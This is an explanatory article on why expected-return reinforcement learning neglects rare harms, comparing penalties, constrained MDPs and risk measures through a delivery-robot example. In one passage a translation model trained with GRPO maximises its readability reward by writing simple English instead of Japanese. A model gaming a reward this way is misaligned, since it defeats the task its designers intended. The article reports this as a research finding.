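# Rare but critical objectives in reinforcement learning: why expected return neglects them, and constrained Markov decision processes as a remedy

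## Expected return, penalties and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes a scoring rule instead of instructions for the task, and relies on a training algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) considers uses that range from a thermostat to a self-driving car.

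Reinforcement learning usually maximizes expected return, an average that weights each outcome by its probability. A rare but critical outcome may therefore add very little to it. One well-known remedy, the constrained Markov decision process, keeps the rare harm out of the return and sets a limit on its expected amount. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Researchers still disagree about when a constraint works better than a heavy penalty, and about whether limiting an average is enough.

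### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state, which contains everything that affects what happens next. For a delivery robot this might be its position, its battery charge and the traffic around it. The agent takes an action, such as crossing the road or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number for that step. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, and "Markov" refers to this independence from earlier history.

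A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It may always take the same action in a given state, or it may randomise, for example by crossing the road 30% of the time and waiting the other 70%.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects over a run. In most formulations later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

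With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. If no single reward exceeds some maximum, the return cannot exceed that maximum divided by 1 − γ. Many tasks, such as making a delivery, do end, and one run from start to finish is called an episode. For these tasks, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

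Two runs of the same policy can produce different returns because the policy and the environment may both be random. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the policy with the highest J. However, J does not measure how much returns vary between runs. For example, a policy with a return of 10 on every run has the same J as one with a return of 20 on half its runs and 0 on the rest.

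A policy-gradient learner runs its current policy for several episodes and records the return of each. It then adjusts the policy, weighting each adjustment by the return, so that actions from high-return episodes become more probable and actions from low-return episodes less so. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this procedure for REINFORCE, one of the earliest policy-gradient algorithms.

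### A delivery robot with two routes

A hypothetical robot repeatedly carries parcels from a depot to the same address by either of two routes. Its operator earns 10.5 per trip on the fast route, where the robot has a collision on 1 trip in 10,000, and 10 per trip on the slow route, where it never has one. Collisions do not reduce these earnings. The operator will accept at most 2 collisions per 100,000 trips.

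| | Pay per trip | Chance of a collision per trip | Expected collisions in 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route every time | 10.5 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Slow route every time | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Most the operator will accept | – | 0.00002 | 2 |

The figures are imaginary, but the example is structured much like one in *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of simulated test environments. In that example, a self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision.

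Each trip is an episode with a single decision, so the return is the reward for that trip and discounting has no effect. A policy is the probability q of taking the fast route. Expected pay is 10 + 0.5q, and the chance of a collision is q/10,000. If the reward is pay alone, training pushes q towards 1. The operator's view of collisions doesn't affect the result, because the reward doesn't include them.

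A 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision looks negligible for one trip but matters much more across a fleet. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* cites the research firm Transforma Insights's figure of 28,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide in 2025 and its forecast of 559,000 by 2035. If each vehicle made one trip a day at the fast route's collision rate, there would be about 3 collisions a day with the 2025 fleet and about 56 with the 2035 fleet. At the rate the operator will accept, the 2035 fleet would have about 11 a day.

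### Penalty, cost and cost limit

The operator can bring collisions into training in two ways.

The simpler way is to subtract a penalty, a fixed amount K, from the reward whenever a collision occurs. A trip by the fast route then earns 10.5 without a collision and 10.5 − K with one, for an average of 10.5 − K/10,000. With K = 100, that average is 10.49, still above the slow route's 10. There is only one reward, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it. But the set-up does not include the figure of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, so the operator has to choose a K, in units of pay per collision, and see what collision rate results.

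The other way starts with a cost, a signal that the operator records separately from the reward. Here the cost is 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the chance of a collision, q/10,000. Recording a cost does not by itself change behaviour. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot incurs a cost each time it runs into clutter, but OpenAI found that agents trained only on the task reward often behaved unsafely.

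The agent's behaviour changes once the operator adds a cost limit d, the highest expected cost a policy may have, which is 0.00002 in the example. A policy that respects the limit is feasible, and the agent's task is now to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Always taking the fast route exceeds the limit fivefold, but any policy that takes it on at most one trip in five is feasible, including one that always takes the slow route. An MDP with one or more costs and limits of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

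Training under a constraint often involves a fine, as training with a penalty does, but the designer chooses a different quantity in each case. In OpenAI's car example, a designer who uses a penalty sets the fine for collisions at the start, keeps it fixed, and learns the resulting collision rate through training. A designer who uses a constraint sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate. This adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the price of violating the constraint.

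Researchers use these terms more loosely. Kushwaha and colleagues, for example, also call cost functions "penalty functions", although a cost in their formulation is a separate signal with its own limit.

A cost limit of this type applies to an average over trips, so it does not forbid a collision on any particular trip. An operator who runs 50,000 trips exactly at the limit should expect one collision but might see none or three. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this kind of limit from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step, such as a torque limit that a robot arm cannot exceed even once without damage.

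The limit also has to be on the same scale as the expected cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) makes this explicit, because many tasks state their limit as a plain sum per episode while the theory uses discounted sums. Suppose an engineer treats the robot's working life as one endless series of trips and discounts by γ = 0.99 per trip. A steady expected cost of 0.00002 per trip then adds up to 0.00002 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.002, so the correct limit is 0.002. Leaving the limit at 0.00002 would allow no more than 2 collisions in 10 million trips, instead of the intended 2 in 100,000.

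### What makes an objective rare

Collisions are the standard example, but objectives can be rare in different ways.

A safety event is a rare, harmful outcome of an ordinary action. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported one in Estonia, where a delivery robot moved into traffic and caused a collision with a bus, injuring nine people.

Pavement robots seldom encounter rare users such as people on mobility scooters, because most of the people they meet are on foot. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that on 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, a Serve Robotics robot kept swerving into the path of a mobility scooter ridden by the disability advocate Mark Chaney, then braked suddenly, and the two collided. Serve Robotics states that its robot recognises wheelchairs and people who use mobility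 aids, and that it will yield or pull off the sidewalk for them. A faulty sensor or map could have caused either this incident or the Estonian one as easily as a badly weighted reward could, so neither is evidence about how the robots were trained.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues raise the same concern about recommender systems, which have to work for every user, and factory algorithms, which have to work for every robot. Good average performance is not enough in these cases, so they propose measuring performance separately for each group. Suppose a pavement robot meets a scooter user on 1 trip in 1,000 and blocks the way every time. Its failure rate is 0.1% per trip but 100% per encounter with a scooter user. An operator who wants to protect these users with a cost limit has to decide which rate to limit.

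Occasional maintenance is a different case because the rare thing is an action that the agent needs to take, and that earns nothing when it takes it. A simple example is recharging a battery, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list minimum battery levels among the safety requirements of a physical system. A delivery robot that stops to recharge gives up a paid trip now, while the benefit of not running flat in the road comes later and is therefore discounted. An operator could represent this as a penalty for running flat, or as a cost of 1 for every step that the robot spends below the minimum charge. Charge is easy to measure, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also point out that physical systems typically provide no observation of wear on motors and joints, so the agent may have no information showing that a service is due.

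### The positions in dispute

One view is that the designer should keep a single reward and make the penalty for the rare event large enough. A second is that the designer should record the event as a cost and limit its expected value. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, proposes this as the standard formalism for safe exploration, meaning trial-and-error learning that avoids dangerous errors. A third is that the designer should replace the average with a measure of the bad cases, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes CVaR as a possible substitute for expected cost in the constraint.

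## Why rare objectives count for little in an average

Because expected return weights outcomes by their probability, each possible outcome of a trip contributes its probability multiplied by its stake, meaning the amount by which that outcome raises or lowers the return:

expected return = (probability₁ × stake₁) + (probability₂ × stake₂) + …

Expected return multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A collision with a penalty of 100 that happens on 1 trip in 10,000 therefore lowers the average by 0.01, as much as a scuffed wheel with a penalty of 0.01 on every trip. A rare objective affects training only if its reward or penalty is large enough to make up for its low probability.

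### The break-even penalty

A penalty of 100 leaves the delivery robot on the fast route, because the extra pay of 0.5 per trip is 50 times that 0.01. The two routes draw level when

penalty = extra pay per trip / chance of a collision = 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000

This break-even penalty is nearly 500 trips' pay, and it is inversely proportional to the probability of a collision. If better brakes cut the collision rate to 1 in 1,000,000, the operator would need a penalty of 500,000 to keep the slow route competitive.

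The same formula gives the highest collision rate that a given penalty allows. With a penalty of 100, the fast route has the higher expected return until collisions reach 0.5/100, or 1 trip in 200. An operator who sets the penalty at 100 has in effect accepted collisions up to that rate, perhaps without calculating it.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did a similar calculation for published self-driving research. They found nine reward functions with enough detail to score three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. Knox and colleagues then worked out how many kilometres per collision each function required before driving scored better than staying parked. None of the nine required safer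 driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

These stakes are low partly because of how designers choose them. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned something satisfactory. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes a collision penalty that the designer sets by hand, although some designs scale it with the damage or the speed of impact.

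Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties small. Early in training the car drives badly, so a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, a 2023 study of agents that defend a computer network, capped the largest penalty at 100 because bigger ones were expected to slow learning.

### Rare users and pooled preferences

The same arithmetic applies to rare kinds of user. Suppose a delivery robot could wait longer at each door, and that the 1% of users who move slowly would each gain 10 units from the wait while every other user would lose 0.2. The average gains 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and loses 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, so training drops the behaviour, even though each slow-moving user gains 50 times what each other user loses. Each slow-moving user would have to gain more than 19.8 units for the wait to raise the average.

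That calculation includes the rare users' full stake. Many language models instead learn their reward from people's choices, which reflect stakes less accurately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict which response they will choose. The language model is then trained to maximise those scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the usual preference model assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences.

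*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models each annotator as having a personal utility for each response. An annotator is more likely to choose a response the more its utility exceeds the alternative's. The developer averages these choice probabilities over all annotators and fits one reward function to the result.

A comparison records which option someone prefers, but very little about how much is at stake. In the standard logistic version of this model, the 1% of the waiting robot's users who gain 10 units from the longer wait choose it almost every time. The others, who lose 0.2, still choose it 45% of the time, because small differences produce noisy choices. Across all users, the longer wait is chosen 45.6% of the time, and its fitted reward is 0.18 below that of the shorter wait. If the rare users' gain rises from 10 units to 100, the true average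 favours the longer wait by 0.8. But those users were already choosing it nearly every time, so the pooled figure stays at 45.6% and the learned reward is still lower for the longer wait.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the result of pooling as a utility function for a "mythical" representative user. It measures the damage as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model delivers. A distorted reward can fail to maximise average utility, so the criticism applies even if average utility is the only goal.

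Even a large minority can lose out. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and a model trained on the average becomes direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. The paper is a position paper, but it cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. *PAFO* (2026) also treats a reward model trained on mixed data as a model of the majority, and trains it further on each minority group's data.

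### Maintenance and discounting

Maintenance can have almost no effect on the return even when skipping it is certain to cause harm, because discounting shrinks distant losses just as a low probability shrinks unlikely ones. Suppose a robot that skips a service will break down 2,000 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the return multiplies that loss by 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so a loss of 1,000,000 counts for only about 0.002 when the robot decides whether to stop for service. If stopping means giving up one unit of reward, the loss from the breakdown would have to be more than 500 million for stopping to improve the return.

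The result depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the multiplier is about 0.14 and the same breakdown counts for roughly 135,000, far more than the service. Yet designers often choose γ to help the algorithm learn rather than to express how much the future matters. Knox and colleagues note that the undiscounted sum is generally considered correct for tasks that end, such as a drive, but that nearly all the papers they examined discounted anyway to aid training. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with γ = 0.99 and observed that such agents optimise only for rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

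### Reward clipping

Even if a designer sets the right reward for a rare event, the training code may change it. Neural networks make larger adjustments after larger errors, so a rare, very large reward can cause an adjustment that undoes earlier learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to predict numbers that were at most 1,023, apart from every thousandth one, which was 65,535. The ordinary training method needed small adjustments to keep the large examples from disrupting learning, so the network barely improved between them.

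Reward clipping, a common fix, replaces any reward outside a preset range with the nearest end of that range. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that the code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, rescales rewards and then clips them, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10.

A simplified version of that procedure makes the delivery robot favor the fast route even when the operator enters the break-even penalty of 5,000. The code first divides each reward by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, which is about 50 over a long run of fast-route trips. The reward for an uneventful fast trip becomes 0.21, for a slow trip 0.20, and for a collision about −100. The two routes still have equal average rewards at this point because every reward has shrunk in the same proportion. The code then clips −100 to −10.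 Collisions now lower the fast route's average by only 0.001, while its uneventful trips earn 0.01 more than slow trips, so the fast route has the higher average. The operator would have to enter about 50,000 to make the routes equal again, and could not tell why from the reward function.

Van Hasselt and colleagues documented a real case in DQN, the algorithm that first learned to play many Atari games with a single set of settings. DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns far less, but after clipping both counted as 1. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts. Another agent received the unclipped rewards and used an adaptive rescaling method called Pop-Art to keep training stable. It learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Clipping had removed the difference in stakes, which, as van Hasselt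 and colleagues put it, makes the agent optimise the frequency of rewards instead of their sum.

*Graying the black box* (2016) describes a closer match to a rare objective than ghosts, which are not especially rare. In its version of Pac-Man, a brick earns 1 point, and a bonus box worth 100 points occasionally appears for a short time. The paper identifies the box as a case where the effects of reward clipping are clearly visible.

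Clipping sometimes leads to a better outcome. The clipped agent did better than the Pop-Art agent on 25 of 57 games. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent rushed to destroy a high-scoring mothership, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and earned more points in the long run. But a designer can't rely on this. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) warns that clipping changes the problem the agent is solving and can prevent it from finding the best policy for the original problem.

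### Normalised advantages

Training methods for language models often rescale rewards within small groups. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, a score for how it did compared with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two responses. Rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. An extreme reward can have a larger advantage in a larger group, but only up to a limit, which *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives as (n − 1)/√n for a group of n. The limit is 1.5 for a group of 4 and about 14 for a group of 200.

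Suppose GRPO trains the delivery robot on groups of eight trips, four by each route. Because of this limit, no collision penalty, however large, would make the robot prefer the slow route. In a group without a collision, each fast trip has an advantage of 0.94 and each slow trip −0.94, although their rewards differ by only 0.5. About 1 group in 2,500 contains a collision. In that group, the colliding trip gets about −2.47 and every other trip about 0.35, whether the penalty is 5,000 or 5 million. That is too small to offset the preference for the fast route that training learns from the other groups.

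GRPO divides every reward in a group by the same number, which preserves the relative weights of the objectives within that group (Hu, Jing and colleagues, *CorrGRPO*, 2026). A large term increases that number and so shrinks the update from the whole group. The trip with the collision is still clearly the worst of the eight in its group, but the group counts for no more than one without a collision.

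Wang's experiments confirm that normalisation can cancel out the size of a reward term. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a simulated environment and added a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, the bonus accounted for most of the remaining variation, and normalisation scaled it up to full strength. Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and task success ended at 1% or less each time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus. The size that the designer chose for the term had almost no effect, as in the case where normalisation shrank a vital term.

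Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, used GRPO to train models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more between outputs, so it dominated the advantages. A small Llama model's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, accuracy rose slightly and readability stayed close to its starting level. Neither objective was rare, so this is indirect evidence about rare events. But it suggests that an objective nearly every output satisfies has little influence on the advantages, because its reward hardly varies within a group.

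Normalisation can also help a rare objective when the penalty for failing is small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Suppose one response in eight fails and loses a single point. Its reward is 0.875 below the group mean, and the division turns this into an advantage of −2.47. A collision with a penalty of 5,000 starts much further below the mean, but the division shrinks its advantage to the same −2.47.

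Rescaling did not prevent good results in at least one safety application. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026) trained an agent to switch off power lines that might start wildfires. They standardised the rewards within each episode because line failures produced penalties orders of magnitude larger than ordinary costs. In a simulated extreme fire, the agent had 0.20 line failures per episode, compared with 1.14 for the better of two conventional planning methods. However, heavily loaded lines there could fail up to 90% of the time, so the agent had many failures to learn from. The planning methods also relied on a less accurate model of the risk, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of standardising.

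One way to fix this is to normalise each objective separately and then weight it, which is how Liu and colleagues let designers set priorities. They found that even large weights sometimes fail when one objective is much easier than another, because the model keeps optimising the easy one. Rescaling also doesn't help with a collision that never occurs during training.

### Three diagnoses

A robot may take the fast route and collide 10 times in 100,000 trips for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different response. One way to tell them apart is to ask the operator how much extra pay would make one more collision acceptable.

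If the answer is 50,000 and the reward function uses 100, the stake was set too low, and the averaging worked correctly on a wrong number. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined fit this diagnosis well. It also covers stakes that are shrunk before they reach the algorithm by pooled comparisons, a short-sighted discount factor, clipping or normalisation. It favours the first of the three positions in dispute, a single reward with a large enough penalty, provided that the penalty reaches the algorithm intact. Under group normalisation, for example, the designer has to change the training method as well as the penalty.

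If a collision really does only 100 of damage, perhaps because it means a scraped bumper, then maximizing the average makes a fair trade. The slow route would give up 5,000 in pay for every 100 of damage avoided. Knox and colleagues argue that fuel and collisions both belong in a driving reward, and that doing worse on one to do better on the other can improve the overall outcome if the weights are right. In this case, a single reward with the penalty at its true value is the better choice, because a strict cost limit would only make the operator worse off.

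Fairness is harder to judge when the gains and losses fall on different people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives some support for adding them up, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the theorem to reinforcement learning. Suppose a group's preferences follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so it allows giving slow-moving users more weight than everyone else.

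Whether to treat an unusual answer in human feedback as noise also depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designer's judgement from those whose views carry their own authority. Treating unusual answers as noise may be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it can cause what the paper calls majoritarian collapse, a failure to take minority preferences into account when it is ethically important to do so.

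The operator might instead refuse to trade the rare objective against the others. Perhaps no amount of pay justifies more than 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, or a scooter user's access to the pavement should not be weighed against other pedestrians' convenience. If so, no finite penalty is right, whatever its size, because any finite penalty sets a rate at which the objective can be traded.

Liu and colleagues express priority within a single reward by giving the easier reward only when the response has met a threshold on the more important one. This worked better than larger weights in their experiments, but it does little for rare events. If the robot received no reward for trips with a collision, it would lose 10.5 on 1 fast trip in 10,000, which is the same as a collision penalty of 10.5.

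Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single standard reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out giving safety strict priority, so that the other objective matters only between equally safe policies. It also rules out meeting a safety threshold first and then maximising the other objective. Their result concerns the ranking of all policies, which they consider the right test because training rarely finds the best one. An ordinary reward can often make a single chosen policy rank highest, which is a much weaker requirement.

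The second position, a separate constraint, therefore suits an objective that must not be traded for gains on other objectives, if the operator can state an acceptable average rate. The third position, a measure of the bad cases themselves, is better suited if the objection is that any average lets good trips make up for terrible ones.

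## The case for one reward with a large enough penalty

The most direct way to fix a neglected objective is to keep the single reward and increase the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, point out that a designer who adds a constraint has to write a cost function as well as a reward function and change what the algorithm optimises. Writing a good cost function can be as hard as writing a good reward, so they would rather put the effort into the reward. On this view, a delivery robot that keeps taking the fast route under a penalty of 100 needs a larger penalty.

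For this to work, a suitable number has to exist and the designer has to be able to find it.

### The reward hypothesis

The belief that a large enough penalty exists follows from the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. According to the hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward.

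Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis is true of. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They proved that a reward function can reproduce the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms. For the operator of the delivery robot, these come to the following:

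- **Completeness.** The operator can compare any two gambles, even if the answer is that they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** An operator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** An operator who prefers the slow route to the fast one still prefers it when a coin toss may cancel the trip on either route.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
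- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a utility for each complete history. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth so that this utility breaks down into rewards for single steps. An operator that could tolerate two collisions but would lose its licence at the third violates the fifth axiom, because the harm from a collision depends on how many came before it. Including the number of past collisions in each observation solves the problem, since the third collision can then have a different reward from the first.

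Continuity matters most for rare events. The operator ranks an uneventful fast trip above a slow trip, and a slow trip above a collision. Continuity implies that at some chance of a collision, p, the operator finds the fast and slow routes equally good. A penalty of 0.5/p, the break-even penalty for that chance, reproduces this indifference. The theorem also shows that the reward function is unique apart from its scale. So once the operator measures everything in units of pay, its attitude to risk determines the penalty without any tuning by trial and error.

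Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that a taxi company cares about safety, punctuality and energy use, and cannot easily reduce them to one number. They accept that several reward signals can express more goals than a single signal can, but note that the extra goals each violate at least one axiom. Another objection is that people's choices often violate the axioms, as decades of psychology experiments have found. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people pursue a goal is separate from what the goal is.

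They also concede that the goal in a constrained MDP can violate independence and continuity. A supporter of the single reward therefore has to argue either that such a goal is irrational or that the operator doesn't really hold it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because an operator who says that no gain could justify any risk of a collision would have to keep every robot in the depot.

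### Penalties when failure is avoidable

Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows that a penalty exists for any goal that fits the axioms. The designer still has to calculate it for a particular task, and the right size may depend on preferences that nobody has measured. Other researchers have therefore looked for a penalty that is certain to be large enough to make the best policy avoid failure, even if the ordinary rewards strongly favour taking the risk.

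Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, start from a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. They call this state irrecoverable because a collision is certain before it happens. They assume that the engineer can list the safety violations, such as the collision itself, but does not know which states are irrecoverable. H* is the maximum number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. For the car, this is roughly the time it takes to stop.

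In their version of the task, a violation is permanent. The agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and pays a penalty at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action as long as

penalty per step > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

The proof compares the highest possible return after an unsafe action with the lowest possible return after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max per step for H* steps, and then it receives the penalty at every step forever. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations indefinitely, so it earns at least r_min at every step. The inequality holds when the highest unsafe return is less than the lowest safe return.

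With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives these thresholds:

| H* (steps) | Penalty per step | Total discounted penalty, counted from the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |

The per-step figures for short delays look small because the agent incurs them at every step for ever, which multiplies them by 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A longer delay raises the threshold because the agent can collect more reward before the violation (up to 9.6 in 10 steps and 63 in 100) and because discounting shrinks a later penalty more. The bottom row applies to a robot that skips a service and then can't avoid a breakdown 1,000 steps later.

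Thomas and colleagues turned this formula into a training algorithm. After each episode, the algorithm recalculates the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It also learns a model of the environment and trains partly on short simulated runs, so the agent encounters some violations in simulation instead of in reality. These runs should be longer than H*, but the designer usually doesn't know H*, and the model's errors build up over longer runs. The experiments used runs of 10 steps with γ = 0.99.

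*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to agents that learn only from recorded data. It uses the comparison to decide how low to set the estimated reward for unsafe actions and for actions that the data barely covers. It also estimates cost separately.

A large enough penalty can keep the agent safe without distorting the task. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when the best policy under a penalty is also the best policy under a strict ban on failure. A state is viable if the agent can avoid failure forever from there. If there is an upper limit on how long the agent can last after leaving the viable states, then there is a finite threshold, and with any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure and collects as much reward as the ban allows. In theory, setting the penalty too high does no harm, because an agent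 that never fails never incurs it.

The threshold depends on the time to failure, the discount factor and the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of time with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, and a badly designed reward function gives it 1 unit per second while it falls off the near edge. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and about 295 if it lasts five. They therefore advise designers to apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, which here is when the robot goes over the edge.

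They show the effect of the other rewards with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward only for settling into its intended orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 for every step spent near the right height, regardless of speed, the threshold rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect rewards while passing through that height. A different reward function, which deducted reward for high speed and for using the thruster, needed a penalty of 136 because the deductions made staying in orbit unattractive.

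Each change to the ordinary rewards can change how large the penalty must be, so a designer can't set the penalty once and then keep adjusting the rest of the reward.

### The Minmax penalty

The proofs by Thomas and colleagues and by Massiani and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible outcome. The delivery robot's fast route doesn't meet this assumption, since it only occasionally leads to a collision. Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow actions to have random outcomes. They consider tasks that always end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and they don't discount rewards. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever state the agent starts from.

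They illustrate the problem with a walk along a short chain of states. The agent loses 1 unit of reward per step, and the unsafe state is closer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is small, the agent heads there to end the episode sooner. If every action works as intended, any penalty above 2 makes it walk to the goal. The required penalty grows as the agent's actions become less reliable, because choosing the right action then does less to improve its chance of ending safely.

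Two properties of the environment set the size of the penalty. The diameter D is the longest average time to reach an ending, over all policies and starting states. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, there is a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. In the chain, if an action goes wrong with probability p below one half, C is 1 − 2p, so it falls from 1 when actions are fully reliable to 0.1 when they go wrong 45% of the time.

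If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is

the lower of R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/C

A designer can replace the usual reward for entering an unsafe terminal state with a penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that if the reward for every such state is below a certain threshold, normally a large negative number, all optimal policies are safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimal policy is not the safest one. Then from some state, another policy's probability of ending safely is higher by at least C. The riskier policy can make up for this only through ordinary rewards, where it gains at most R_max − R_min per step for D steps. But its extra risk lowers its expected return by at least C times the size of the penalty, which is more than it can gain, so it can't be optimal.

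For the delivery robot, R_min is 10 and R_max is 10.5. A trip is a single decision, so D is 1. The two routes differ in their chance of a safe ending by 0.0001, so C is 0.0001, and the formula gives

(10 − 10.5) × 1/0.0001 = −5,000

This agrees with the break-even penalty of 5,000, except that the two penalties are defined slightly differently. The break-even penalty is subtracted from the trip's reward of 10.5, so a trip with a collision has a total reward of −4,989.5, while the Minmax penalty replaces the trip's reward.

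As with the break-even penalty, rarer harms need larger penalties. C can't exceed the chance of harm under the riskiest policy. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, D/C is at least 10,000.

The 2023 paper also claimed that any reward above the Minmax figure makes the optimal policy unsafe. The delivery robot is a narrow counterexample. If a collision earns −4,995, which is milder than −5,000, the fast route averages 9.9995, still less than the slow route. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a poster on a revised version of the theory, replaced the exact figure with lower and upper bounds. It also proved that estimating the smallest sufficient penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

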